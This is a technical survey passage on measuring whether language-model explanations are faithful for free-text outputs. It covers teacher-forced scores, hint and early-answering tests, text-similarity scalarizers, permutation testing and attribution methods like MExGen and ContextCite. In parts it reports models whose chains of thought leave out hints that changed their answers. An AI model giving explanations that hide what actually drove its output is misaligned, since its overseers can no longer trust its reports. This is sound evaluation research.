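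In real texts, unlike in the example, removing a passage also affects other tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) compares how well a model predicts tokens in government reports of about 32,000 tokens when given the full text and when given only a nearby stretch of 4,096 tokens. Only 1.42% of tokens were easy to predict with the full text but much harder without the distant part. Another 25.20% were easy with the full text and became more probable without the distant part. Such gains can cancel out a drop in probability elsewhere. If each of the other 39 tokens in the Edinburgh sentence became 12% more probable, the mean would not fall, even though the city had changed. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) similarly gives a theoretical result that the average loss on a text can come arbitrarily close to zero while the model makes a confident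 mistake.

Teacher forcing also hides influence. Suppose the sentence goes on to call Edinburgh the Scottish capital and place the office near Waverley station. Without the passage, the model might have written "Manchester" and then described Manchester. But the tester supplies "Edinburgh" before scoring the words that follow, so "Scottish" and "Waverley" stay about as probable as they were with the passage. The passage was responsible for all of these words, but the score reflects its influence only at "Edinburgh". The same can happen inside a name. Amara and colleagues show a tokenizer splitting "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas", and "ayas" is close to certain after "Himal" whatever the input contained.

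The teacher-forced sum is the exact log-probability of the original text, so it measures how likely the model is to write that text again, but the tester wants to know what the model would write instead. The score can therefore exaggerate an influence. In the Feynman texts, "Queens, New York" was far more common than "New York City". If deleting a passage reversed that, the probability of "Queens" would fall sharply, even though the model would still place his birth in the same city.

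Looking at individual tokens avoids the averaging. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) identifies the answer tokens that depend on the context and compares each with an alternative the model produces without the context. But it keeps the earlier tokens of the original answer fixed, so it still misses the context's influence on words that follow from an earlier choice.

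### One output contains many decisions

The model's remark that small children can move about on board explains only one decision in the travel advice, the recommendation of the train. Suppose a tester deletes the mention of children from the request, and the new page still recommends the train but no longer has a paragraph about snacks and pushchairs. The explanation was wrong, because the children made no difference to the recommendation. But a score for the whole page would count in the explanation's favor, because a good deal of the text changed.

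Judging whether an explanation is complete is just as difficult. A one-word answer has one decision to explain, but nobody has a list of all the decisions in a page of advice, so a tester can't calculate what share of them the rationale covers.

Even a good explanation doesn't let a reader predict the exact words of a free-text output, so a test that required this would fail every explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that explains that a summary should include the key event. Given an article on the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, a reader can expect the summary to mention the ceremony but cannot predict how it will be worded.

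Amara and colleagues consider a token worth explaining only if some part of the input significantly influenced it, which often excludes function words such as "a" and "the". In "My grandmother is a loving", one might ask why the model wrote "loving", but hardly why it wrote "a". They point out that any explanation of a token like "a" can pass as faithful, because the model is likely to predict it again whichever input words the tester keeps. If a tester averages sufficiency over every token in the output, a useless highlight gets credit for tokens the model would have predicted anyway.

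In summarization, *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) found that more than two thirds of the generation steps relied heavily on the source document. Highlighting parts of the document explains little about the remaining steps, which make up less than a third. The study used older models, and the share will differ for current ones.

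Amara and colleagues suggest that people choose which tokens are worth explaining, with the system's users helping to build the test data. This is sensible, but it requires testers to make a choice they would not face with a fixed list of answers. Two testers who pick different tokens may reach different scores for the same rationale.

### A hint with no option to point to

A hint test counts only switches to the option the hint names. Suppose a tester adds "My sister thinks we should fly" to the travel request. The model might recommend the plane. Or it might keep recommending the train but add a paragraph about flights, or drop a warning about airport queues. The test has no rule for deciding which of these responses follow the hint.

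A mention of the hint is also harder to interpret in free text. A professor's opinion shouldn't settle an exam question, so reasoning that credits the professor suggests that the hint influenced the answer. The sister's opinion is a normal part of the request, and good advice would probably address it even if it had no effect on the recommendation. Zaman and Srivastava note a version of this problem in multiple-choice tests, where a chain of thought may mention the hint only in a final check of the answer. They therefore use a language model as a judge instead of searching for keywords. With free text, the judge has to distinguish a courteous reply to the sister from an admission that her opinion mattered.

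Free text also has no ready-made chance level. The tester has to define a property, such as "recommends flying", and measure how often it appears without the hint. Suppose the model recommends flying in 30% of its answers, with or without the hint. A tester who compares one answer written without the hint to one written with it will see a switch to flying $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$ of the time. In all of these cases, an explanation that leaves out the sister is correct, but the hint test would count it as unfaithful.

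Young lists the multiple-choice format as a limitation of his study and says results may differ when the answer format is unconstrained. He also expects open-ended tasks to give models more freedom to construct alternative justifications. If so, readers would find it harder to notice an omitted influence in open-ended tasks, where the hint test is also hardest to run.

### Reasoning that already contains a draft

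The tester can run the early-answering test on a multiple-choice question by cutting the chain of thought after any sentence and asking the model for the letter of its answer. On a writing task, the model has to write a whole text after each cut, and these texts will differ in wording even if the missing reasoning had no effect.

The reasoning may also contain a version of the text. A prompt in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025), for example, tells the model to end its thinking with a draft unless the request is really easy. The draft should be much shorter than the final piece but not vague. If the tester cuts the reasoning before the draft, the model has to compose the text from a plan, whereas after the draft it can largely expand what is already there.

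The result then depends heavily on where the draft begins. Suppose the reasoning has 20 sentences and the draft starts after the sixteenth. The output will keep changing until 80% of the reasoning is included, which looks like strong dependence on the reasoning. But each cut before that point removes the draft as well as the reasons, so the changes may only show that the model had no draft to work from. If the draft starts after the fourth sentence, the output settles early and the dependence looks weak, even if those four sentences determined every decision in the text.

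Moving the final cut to just before the draft only partly solves this. A model may try out phrases and whole paragraphs while still planning, so the tester has to decide where planning ends and writing begins.

Even for short answers, the early-answering score is sensitive to this kind of content. *CRoS* inserts one sentence that reveals the answer at different positions in a chain of thought and leaves the other steps unchanged. The score ranges from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the position. *CRoS* argues that cutting off a chain confounds the causal role of the reasoning with the loss of information in the missing part. A draft reveals far more of the final output than one sentence does.

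The same paper gives a reason not to treat the score as a measure of faithfulness. The researchers trained a model to do better on early answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 20.2% of the time before this training and 4.8% after. The training also made the chains much shorter and less informative, which probably explains much of the drop.

### Deleted input and remembered facts

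Tests of highlights delete some of the input and often leave fragments that nobody would write. Amara and colleagues warn that such inputs may be unlike the text the model was trained on. The output may then change because the prompt is odd, even if the missing words didn't matter. Filling the gaps with padding or random words introduces a different bias, because the result depends partly on how much the replacements differ in meaning from the original words. The 2021 work on summarization tried masking words instead of deleting them, and showing the model whole sentences instead of scattered words. Whole sentences read more naturally, but they are coarser than the words a highlight may pick out.

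A model that writes free text can respond to a damaged prompt in more ways than a classifier can. It may remark that the message seems incomplete, ask for the missing part, or guess and carry on. Given only "family of four", "Edinburgh", "London" and "trains", a current model would probably write a normal page of travel advice. That makes the highlight look sufficient, but the page may rest on general knowledge about family travel, and it does not show that the model relied on those words when it had the full request.

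Memory causes a similar problem when the tester removes a passage. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation page stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. The page supports the model's answer, but the model may have learned the fact in training, in which case removing the page changes nothing and the page gets a score near zero.

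To study this under controlled conditions, Trinh and colleagues trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity passages and compared the passages' scores before and after training. Three of the four methods calculate scores from the probability of the response, and those scores fell after training. The rankings of the passages before and after agreed only weakly, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. They also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the model had already learned, but the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

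If a model relies less on a passage after learning its content, a faithful score for that passage should fall, so the paper goes too far in treating the unstable rankings as a sign that the methods are unfaithful. The experiment does show that a low score is ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or the model may already know what it contains. The main experiment used multiple-choice questions, so this ambiguity does not depend on free text. It probably matters more for free text, though, since a page of advice or a medical explanation draws on a great deal of background knowledge that the prompt did not supply.

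### Gains that did not carry over

One might still hope that a model whose rationales do well on fixed-answer tests will give faithful rationales in general. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, offer some evidence against relying on this. They trained models to write chains of thought from which a second language model, the simulator, could predict their answers to altered questions. The method has four steps:

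1. Make pairs of questions. In the hint setting, the original question contains a hint and the altered one does not. In the more general setting, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking for the least instead of the most, or about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture.
2. Have the model reason about both questions and answer them.
3. Show the simulator the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the model's answer to the altered question. Count the reasoning as faithful if the prediction is right.
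4. Have the model rewrite reasoning that failed, then train it towards the successful versions and away from the failures.

A control simulator sees the model's original answer but not its reasoning, which shows how much the reasoning adds.

The two settings use different metrics. In the hint setting, the simulator has to detect when a hint changed the answer without raising false alarms. Hase and Potts combine the two in a geometric mean:

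$$G = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}.$$

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator detects, and the false-positive rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the hint. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while false positives stayed below 3%. If the false-positive rate were exactly 3%, $G$ would rise from about 34 to 92 out of 100. The overall gain in the hint setting was about 35 points, compared with about 2 points in the general setting, where the metric is the share of correct predictions.

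These figures are on different scales, and the general setting had less room for improvement because typically about 75% of its chains of thought already allowed a correct prediction. But more detailed results also suggest limited transfer. Training in one setting did not help in the other. On two of the four main datasets in the general setting, the control simulator improved too, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict without its reasoning. A fifth dataset, of general-knowledge questions, showed no gain.

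The benefit of training could mostly fail to carry over even to a different kind of hint. For a large Qwen model, training raised $G$ from 34 to 72 with hints for an option, but only from 53 to 57 with hints against one, such as marking it as incorrect.

A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why the general setting was harder. They moved the hint from the original question to the altered one, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it. The model could not know which hint was coming and in effect guessed at random. Hase and Potts suggest that the model has the same difficulty in the general setting, where it can't foresee which feature of the question will change and so doesn't know what to explain. The problem would presumably be worse when the output is a page of advice, because many more features of the request could affect many more decisions.

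The experiment shows that gains can fail to carry over even when the answer format stays the same. It does not measure faithfulness in free text, because the general setting still used two-option benchmark questions with one-token answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related result for classification. Training models to explain themselves faithfully on one task helped on unseen tasks when the explanations named the important words, but models struggled when they had to explain by blanking out words or rewriting the input.

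### What fixed-answer tests are still good for

Low cost is one good reason to keep using these tests. Young paid $48.99 for a language model to judge all 10,276 hint-driven answers in his study. Hase and Potts say a small replication of their training costs about $6.25 and takes about two and a half hours.

Fixed answers also allow tight control. Hase and Potts reduced every question to two options so that any change of answer would be either towards the hinted option or away from it, which rules out ambiguous switches between unhinted options. For comparing two models, or checking whether a training method made any difference, a clean result may be more useful than a noisy measurement on realistic tasks. If a model regularly omits decisive hints on simple questions, users also have reason to doubt its explanations of longer outputs. A good result is weaker evidence about free text, because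 longer outputs contain decisions that the test did not cover.

Some open-ended questions can also be reduced to a finite set of answers. The questions in the *CRoS* hint test, for example, offer no options but have checkable answers that a hint can name. For the travel question, the tester can ask for "train or plane, one word only", or let the model write a page each time and then sort the pages by the transport they recommend.

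Asking for a one-word answer changes the task. The model may recommend something different when it compares prices and journey times over a whole page than when it must answer at once, and a rationale for the one-word answer doesn't explain the page. Sorting the pages by recommendation keeps the original task but discards everything else on the page. Suppose the model recommends the train whether or not the parent mentions loving trains, but when the parent does mention it, the model leaves out that the plane would be cheaper. Both sets of pages recommend the train, so the tester concludes that the remark had no influence. Sorting by whether the page mentions the cheaper fare would reveal the influence, but only if the tester thought to check for the fare.

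## Deciding what counts as a change in a free-text output

Anyone who tests a rationale for a free-text output first has to decide how to turn that text into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the term "scalarizer" for a function that maps a text to a number. They needed one for MExGen, their method for highlighting the parts of an input that influenced a generated text. Social scientists have the same problem when the outcome of an experiment is an essay or a speech. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, call such a function a codebook. One of their examples reduces a candidate's biography to whether the candidate is a lawyer.

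### Scores that compare a text with the original

Write $y^o$ for the original output, $\ell$ for its length in tokens, $x$ for the edited input and $y$ for a new output that the model writes from it. The mean log-probability of the original output, which comes from teacher forcing, needs no new text:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y^o_t \mid y^o_1, \dots, y^o_{t-1}, x).$$

If the output is a single token, the score is the log-probability of a label, so it extends the fixed-answer tests directly. The tester needs the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, because an edit can push an original token out of the short list of likely tokens that some services return. The score's typical error is the dilution of single decisions described earlier.

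The other scalarizers in MExGen need only the text. The simplest uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers $e(y)$ so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

$$\text{sim}(y, y^o) = \frac{e(y) \cdot e(y^o)}{\lVert e(y) \rVert \, \lVert e(y^o) \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Because this single score reflects the whole text, it can miss a changed decision. If two texts discuss the same family, route and fares, but one recommends the train and the other the plane, their embeddings may be almost identical.

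BERTScore compares the texts token by token. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding words, $h_i$ for the new text and $h^o_j$ for the original, and each token is worth its cosine with the closest token in the other text:

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(h_i, h^o_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|y^o|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(h_i, h^o_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

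MExGen uses $F_1$. The score handles synonyms well but can miss a reversal. "The train beats the plane" and "the plane beats the train" contain the same words, so every token in one sentence has a close match in the other.

BARTScore brings in a second language model, which reads the new output and scores how likely it would be to write the original from it:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p_{\text{second}}(y^o_t \mid y^o_1, \dots, y^o_{t-1}, y).$$

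This formula replaces the tested model in the first formula with the second model, and the edited input with the new output, so it dilutes the effect of single decisions in the same way. It is also lopsided. If the new page repeats the original and adds a paragraph on flights, the original stays easy to predict and the score hardly falls.

The last of these scores uses a language-inference model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. If $q_1$ is the probability that the original implies the new text and $q_2$ the probability of the reverse, the score is the log-odds

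$$S(y) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \sqrt{q_1 q_2}.$$

MExGen can also use $q_1$ alone. Unlike the similarity scores, this one should separate "take the train" from "take the plane" sharply. But it works better for sentences than for pages, because two pages that give the same advice seldom imply each other. Each contains details the other lacks, so the score may be low whatever the edit was.

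When Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked parts of the input by importance, the rankings depended on which of these scores they used as the scalarizer. The mean log-probability gave rankings that were noticeably different from the others.

### Groups, checklists and named behaviours

Another approach is to sample many outputs and sort them by what they say. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this to find questions on which a model makes up arbitrary answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

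$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is zero when all the samples agree. A tester of rationales should compare the shares themselves and not the entropy. If an edit moves a model from always recommending the train to always recommending the plane, the entropy is zero both times. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares would be 1.

Grouping can be too fine. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. Long texts are even harder. Farquhar and colleagues noted that if they resampled the sentences of a biography, one version might describe the person's family and the next the person's job. They instead split each biography into separate factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would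 answer.

A checklist applies the same idea to the output under test. The tester splits it into atomic units, such as "recommends the train", "advises booking early" and "warns about airport queues", and checks each new output for each unit. With $u_k(y) = 1$ if output $y$ contains unit $k$ and 0 if not, the score is

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k(y).$$

An average across units can hide a reversed recommendation among 20 minor points, so it is better to report each unit's result as well. A checklist based on the original output won't include anything that appears only after the edit.

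The narrowest measure is the behaviour rate, the share of $n$ sampled outputs that show one named property:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b(y_i),$$

where $b(y_i)$ is 1 if output $i$ shows the property. Either a rule or a judge model can decide this. A rule that searches for "take the train" is free and gives the same verdict every time, but it misses "rail is your best bet" and counts "don't take the train". A judge model copes better with wording but makes errors of its own: in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small judge changed its verdict as intended on only 37.7% of response pairs written to satisfy and to violate a criterion.

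| Measure | What the tester needs from the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | One scoring run per edited input |
| Embedding similarity | Text | One embedding per output |
| BERTScore | Text | One run of a language model per output, then a comparison of all token pairs |
| BARTScore | Text | One run of a second model per pair of texts |
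| Entailment log-odds | Text | One or two runs of an inference model per pair of texts |
| Grouping by meaning | Many sampled texts | Up to 1,560 entailment checks for 40 outputs |
| Checklist of atomic units | Text | One check per unit per output |
| Behaviour rate | Many sampled texts | One rule or judge decision per output |

### Separating an effect from sampling noise

Every measure in the table except the first varies from run to run, even if the input stays the same. The tester therefore needs to know how large a difference chance alone produces:

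1. Sample a batch of outputs from the unedited prompt and a batch from the edited one.
2. Measure the difference between the two batches.
3. Sample a second batch from the unedited prompt and measure how far it differs from the first.
4. Conclude that the edit had an effect only if the difference in step 2 is clearly larger than differences between unedited batches usually are.

One extra batch gives only one example of a chance difference, and sampling hundreds more would take a lot of compute. A permutation test gets these examples from the outputs already collected. The tester pools the edited and unedited outputs, randomly splits them into two batches and measures the difference between the batches, repeating this many times. If the edit had no effect, the difference between the edited and unedited outputs should look like the differences from the random splits.

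*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a simple version called Prompt Detective, which tests whether two batches of answers came from the same system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its model). It averages the embeddings in each batch and takes the cosine between the two averages. Averaging loses the spread, so if an edit made half of the pages more cautious and the other half bolder, the averages might hardly move.

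### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, keep the individual comparisons instead of averaging the embeddings. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, works as follows:

1. Sample $k$ outputs from the original prompt and $k$ from the edited prompt, and compute an embedding for each.
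2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of original outputs. These similarities form the null distribution $P_0$, which shows how much the outputs vary without any edit. Then compute the similarity of every original output to every edited output. These form the alternative distribution $P_1$. With $k = 20$, there are 190 similarities in $P_0$ and 400 in $P_1$.
3. Measure how far apart the two distributions are. This is the effect size, $\omega$. The researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

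$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)},$$

where $M$ is the average of $P_0$ and $P_1$. It is zero if the distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum.

4. Pool the $2k$ outputs, split them at random into two batches and recompute $\omega$. Repeat this $B$ times. If $c$ of the random splits give an effect size at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

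$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+c}{1+B}.$$

The test has to shuffle the outputs, not the similarities between them. Each output appears in many pairs, so the similarities are correlated and shuffling them would give a misleading p-value. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), which first described the method, shuffled the similarities, so anyone implementing it should follow the later version.

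In one experiment, the researchers asked models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to act in a certain role. They expected medical roles to leave the answers alone and the other roles to change them. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05:

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 |
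| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* |
| Reviewer for a machine-learning conference | 0.28* | 0.28* |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* |

None of the medical roles had a significant effect on either model, but five of the eight results for the other roles were significant. An effect size means little by itself, because two finite sets of similarities always differ somewhat. In the table, values of about 0.2 occur even when the test finds no effect.

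The results depend heavily on the embedding model. In the main experiment, which used OpenAI's ada-002, the "doctor" role had no significant effect. With each of three other embedding models, all eight roles had significant effects, including "doctor", with effect sizes as low as 0.03. Rauba and colleagues point out that the comedian and the child still had the largest effects, which is some reassurance about the ranking. But the results conflict on whether "act as a doctor" changes the answer, and nobody can say which is right, since the expectation that a medical role should change nothing was only an assumption.

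The results also depended on prompt length. With prompts of 600 tokens, three of the four medical roles had significant effects and the comedian did not. With prompts of 800 tokens or more, no role had a significant effect.

Embedding the text adds little to the cost of generating the outputs. The researchers estimated that it would cost $2 to $13 for 50,000 edits at January 2025 prices.

### A worked example: the budget and the train

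Suppose a parent's request includes a line about a tight budget, and the model recommends the train "because of your budget". To test this reason, a tester samples 20 answers to the full request and 20 to the request without the budget line. The model recommends the train in 18 answers to the full request and 6 to the shortened one.

No two of the 40 pages have the same wording, with or without the budget line, so comparing exact texts reveals nothing. The behaviour rate, however, falls from 90% to 30%. For two independent batches, the usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is

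$$(0.9 - 0.3) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{20}} = 0.60 \pm 0.24,$$

so the fall is 60 points, give or take 24.

If the true rate is 90%, two batches of 20 outputs from the unedited request would rarely differ by more than 20 percentage points. In a permutation test that shuffled the 40 verdicts, a gap of 60 points or more in either direction would also be rare, occurring about once in 4,000 shuffles.

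The interval is only rough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals of this kind are too narrow for small samples. In their simulations, 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations. If all 20 pages had recommended the train, the formula would give that batch an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, which they recommend for single rates, would run from 84% to 100%. For a difference between two rates, they recommend a Bayesian interval and mention one by Newcombe that combines two Wilson intervals. In the train example, Newcombe's interval runs from 30 to 77 points, and the rough one from 36 to 84. The conclusion still holds, but the effect could be smaller than the rough interval suggests.

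So the stated reason did influence the recommendation, but it wasn't the only influence, since the model still recommends the train 30% of the time without the budget line. If these rates are exact, at most 30 of every 90 train recommendations would have occurred anyway, so the budget line was decisive for at least two thirds of them. We can't tell from the rates whether it was decisive for any particular page. Deleting the line also leaves the budget unstated rather than making it generous. Replacing "tight" with "generous" would be a separate test, and arguably a closer match to what the explanation claims.

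Twenty samples per batch are enough here because the effect is so large. The interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, so halving it to 12 points either way would take 80 samples per batch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the tester would need about 385 per batch.

Taking more samples of one request gives no information about other requests. If the tester takes 20 samples for each of 50 requests, the 1,000 samples are not independent observations, because answers to the same request tend to resemble each other. Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring such clustering produces intervals that are too narrow. A simple remedy is to calculate one difference per request and treat the 50 differences as the data.

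### Whether any edit would have done the same

A change larger than sampling noise shows that the edit had an effect, but not that the edit's meaning caused it. For example, deleting the budget line also shortens the request and changes which sentence comes last.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure is little evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

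They propose comparing each edit with a harmless one of the same size. The tester measures the share of tokens that the edit changes, then has a language model paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same share. Size matters because paraphrasing more of the prompt changes more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of a small Llama model's answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

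The same paper compares this baseline with resampling across 24 combinations of four kinds of edit, three medical questions and two models. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers by more than sampling noise, but 12 of these 14 effects could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. The method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the small model changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than with a paraphrase. Still, a null result doesn't prove that an edit had no effect. A paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter, and the study of the 24 combinations used only 100 patient descriptions.

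Yang and colleagues used fixed answers, and their most sensitive measures need the probability of each answer, so those measures do not apply to free text. A tester can still make the comparison using a behaviour rate. In the budget example, the tester could delete an equally long line about the color of the family's suitcase and sample another 20 pages. If the train rate stayed near 90%, the budget explanation would gain support. If it also fell to 30%, the original result would be weak evidence that the budget mattered.

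### Choosing the behaviour before reading the outputs

A general similarity score is useful for detecting that an output changed, especially when nobody knows what to look for. But it is the wrong measure for testing whether a stated reason caused a stated choice, because a change anywhere else in the output would count as evidence for the reason. If a model writes "I recommend the train because of your budget", the tester should edit the budget in the prompt and compare how often the model recommends the train before and after the edit.

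The tester should also choose the behaviour to measure, and the rule for borderline pages, before reading the outputs. Suppose two batches of 20 pages come from the same prompt, so any difference between them is due to chance. Someone who reads all 40 pages may notice that 9 in one batch mention railcards and only 2 in the other, a difference with a p-value of 0.03. That p-value is misleading because the reader has in effect compared dozens of features and kept the most striking one. With 20 independent features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. Egami and colleagues call this a particularly dangerous kind of "fishing", because a researcher can redefine the outcome itself until an effect appears. They add that it can mislead well-intentioned researchers too.

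If the tester plans to count several behaviours, the standard correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of behaviours. This does not help with behaviours that someone picked out by reading the outputs, because nobody knows how many features the reader considered and rejected.

Researchers can explore outputs to decide what counts as a change, as long as they test on different ones. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) gives a procedure for this. Researchers split the texts in two and give a language model the first half, labelled by group, so that it can propose themes that distinguish the groups. They publicly archive the themes before a person who doesn't know the groups scores the second half for each theme. The procedure also measures how complete the themes are by comparing how well they predict a text's group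 with how well an unrestricted model can. If the themes predict much worse, the edit probably changed something they don't capture.

Splitting leaves only half the outputs for the test. With 10 pages per batch instead of 20, the margin in the train example would grow from 24 to 34 points. Social scientists often have to accept this because they can't easily repeat an experiment, but someone testing a language model can read the first 40 pages, write down what to count, and then sample 40 more for the test.

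## Scoring highlighted parts of the input for generated text

Once a tester can turn an output into a number, highlights for generated text can work much as they do for labels. The tester changes part of the input and scores that part by how much the number changes. But a generated text contains many predictions, so it needs a score for every pair of input and output tokens, while a class label needs only one per input token (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023, *Inseq*). A 300-token request and a 300-token page of advice would give 90,000 scores. The tester has to decide how finely to divide the input and which part of the output to explain.

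### From sentences down to phrases

MExGen, the highlighting method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, divides the input in stages:

1. Split the input into sentences, or into paragraphs if it is very long. Leave out fixed parts of the prompt that nobody wants to explain.
2. Replace one or a few of these units at a time, for instance with a mask token or with words from another language model, and run the model again.
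3. Use a scalarizer to turn each result into a number.
4. Calculate a score for each unit from these numbers.
5. Split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and repeat, leaving the other sentences whole.

The staged approach saves model calls. Suppose an article has 40 sentences of five phrases each, and the method needs ten calls per unit. Scoring all 200 phrases would take 2,000 calls. Scoring the sentences first takes 400. Splitting the top three into phrases then leaves 52 units, and scoring those takes another 520, for a total of 920.

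The simplest way to do step 4 is leave-one-out, which replaces each unit alone and records how far the number falls. The C-LIME algorithm replaces several units at once and fits a linear model to the results. Write $z^{(i)}$ for a list with a 1 for each unit that trial $i$ left alone and a 0 for each unit it replaced, and $S_i$ for the resulting number. The scores are the weights $w$ that minimize

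$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z^{(i)})\left(w^\top z^{(i)} - S_i\right)^2 + \lambda R(w),$$

where $\pi$ sets how much each trial counts and $R$ penalizes complicated solutions. Ordinary LIME runs thousands of trials by default, and they may replace any number of units. C-LIME runs a fixed number per unit, such as ten, and replaces only a few units in each, so the altered inputs stay close to the original.

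The L-SHAP algorithm measures how much a unit matters when some of its neighbors are missing too. For unit $s$, it takes sets $A$ of nearby units, replaces each set with and without $s$, and adds up the differences:

$$\xi_s = \sum_{A} \frac{S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})})}{Z_{|A|}}.$$

Here $x^{(A)}$ is the input with the units in $A$ replaced, and $Z_{|A|}$ is the number of sets of size $|A|$. The method considers only neighboring units, which keeps computation proportional to the length of the input but misses interactions between distant sentences.

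To test the highlights, Monteiro Paes and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring units first and plotted how far the output score moved as they replaced more. They summarized each curve by the area under it, up to 20% of the tokens. A larger area means that the method found influential text sooner. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which scores clusters of tokens and is the default for text in a widely used software library:

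| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| One-sentence news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

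Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that C-LIME consistently outperformed the other methods, but L-SHAP beat it on the longer summaries by DistilBart. Leave-one-out did better than PartitionSHAP in three of the five rows, so a tester with a small budget loses less than expected by using it. The comparison doesn't include random highlights, so we can't tell how much of each area would have come from replacing any 20% of the tokens.

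The same scalarizer produced the highlights and judged them. When the researchers tried other combinations, matching scalarizers generally did best, which is a reason to judge highlights with a different scalarizer from the one that produced them. Highlights based on log-probability did well under all three scores tested. For models that return only text, BERTScore approximated those highlights most closely.

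People judged the methods differently. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought that highlights based on BERTScore explained a summary better than those based on log-probability, and more preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP. The participants saw only the article, the summary and the colored words, so their answers measure plausibility. The researchers acknowledge that the study captures perceived fidelity and that the automated tests measure fidelity more directly.

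### Removing passages at random

*ContextCite* also fits a linear model, but removes many more passages at a time. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the general procedure. The tester draws a random list $v$ of passages to keep, calculates the probability $f(v)$ that the model would write the original response from them, and repeats this with other lists. The tester then fits

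$$\hat{f}(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ becomes the passage's score. In practice, the researchers fit the log-odds of the response instead of its probability, because a linear model suits them better.

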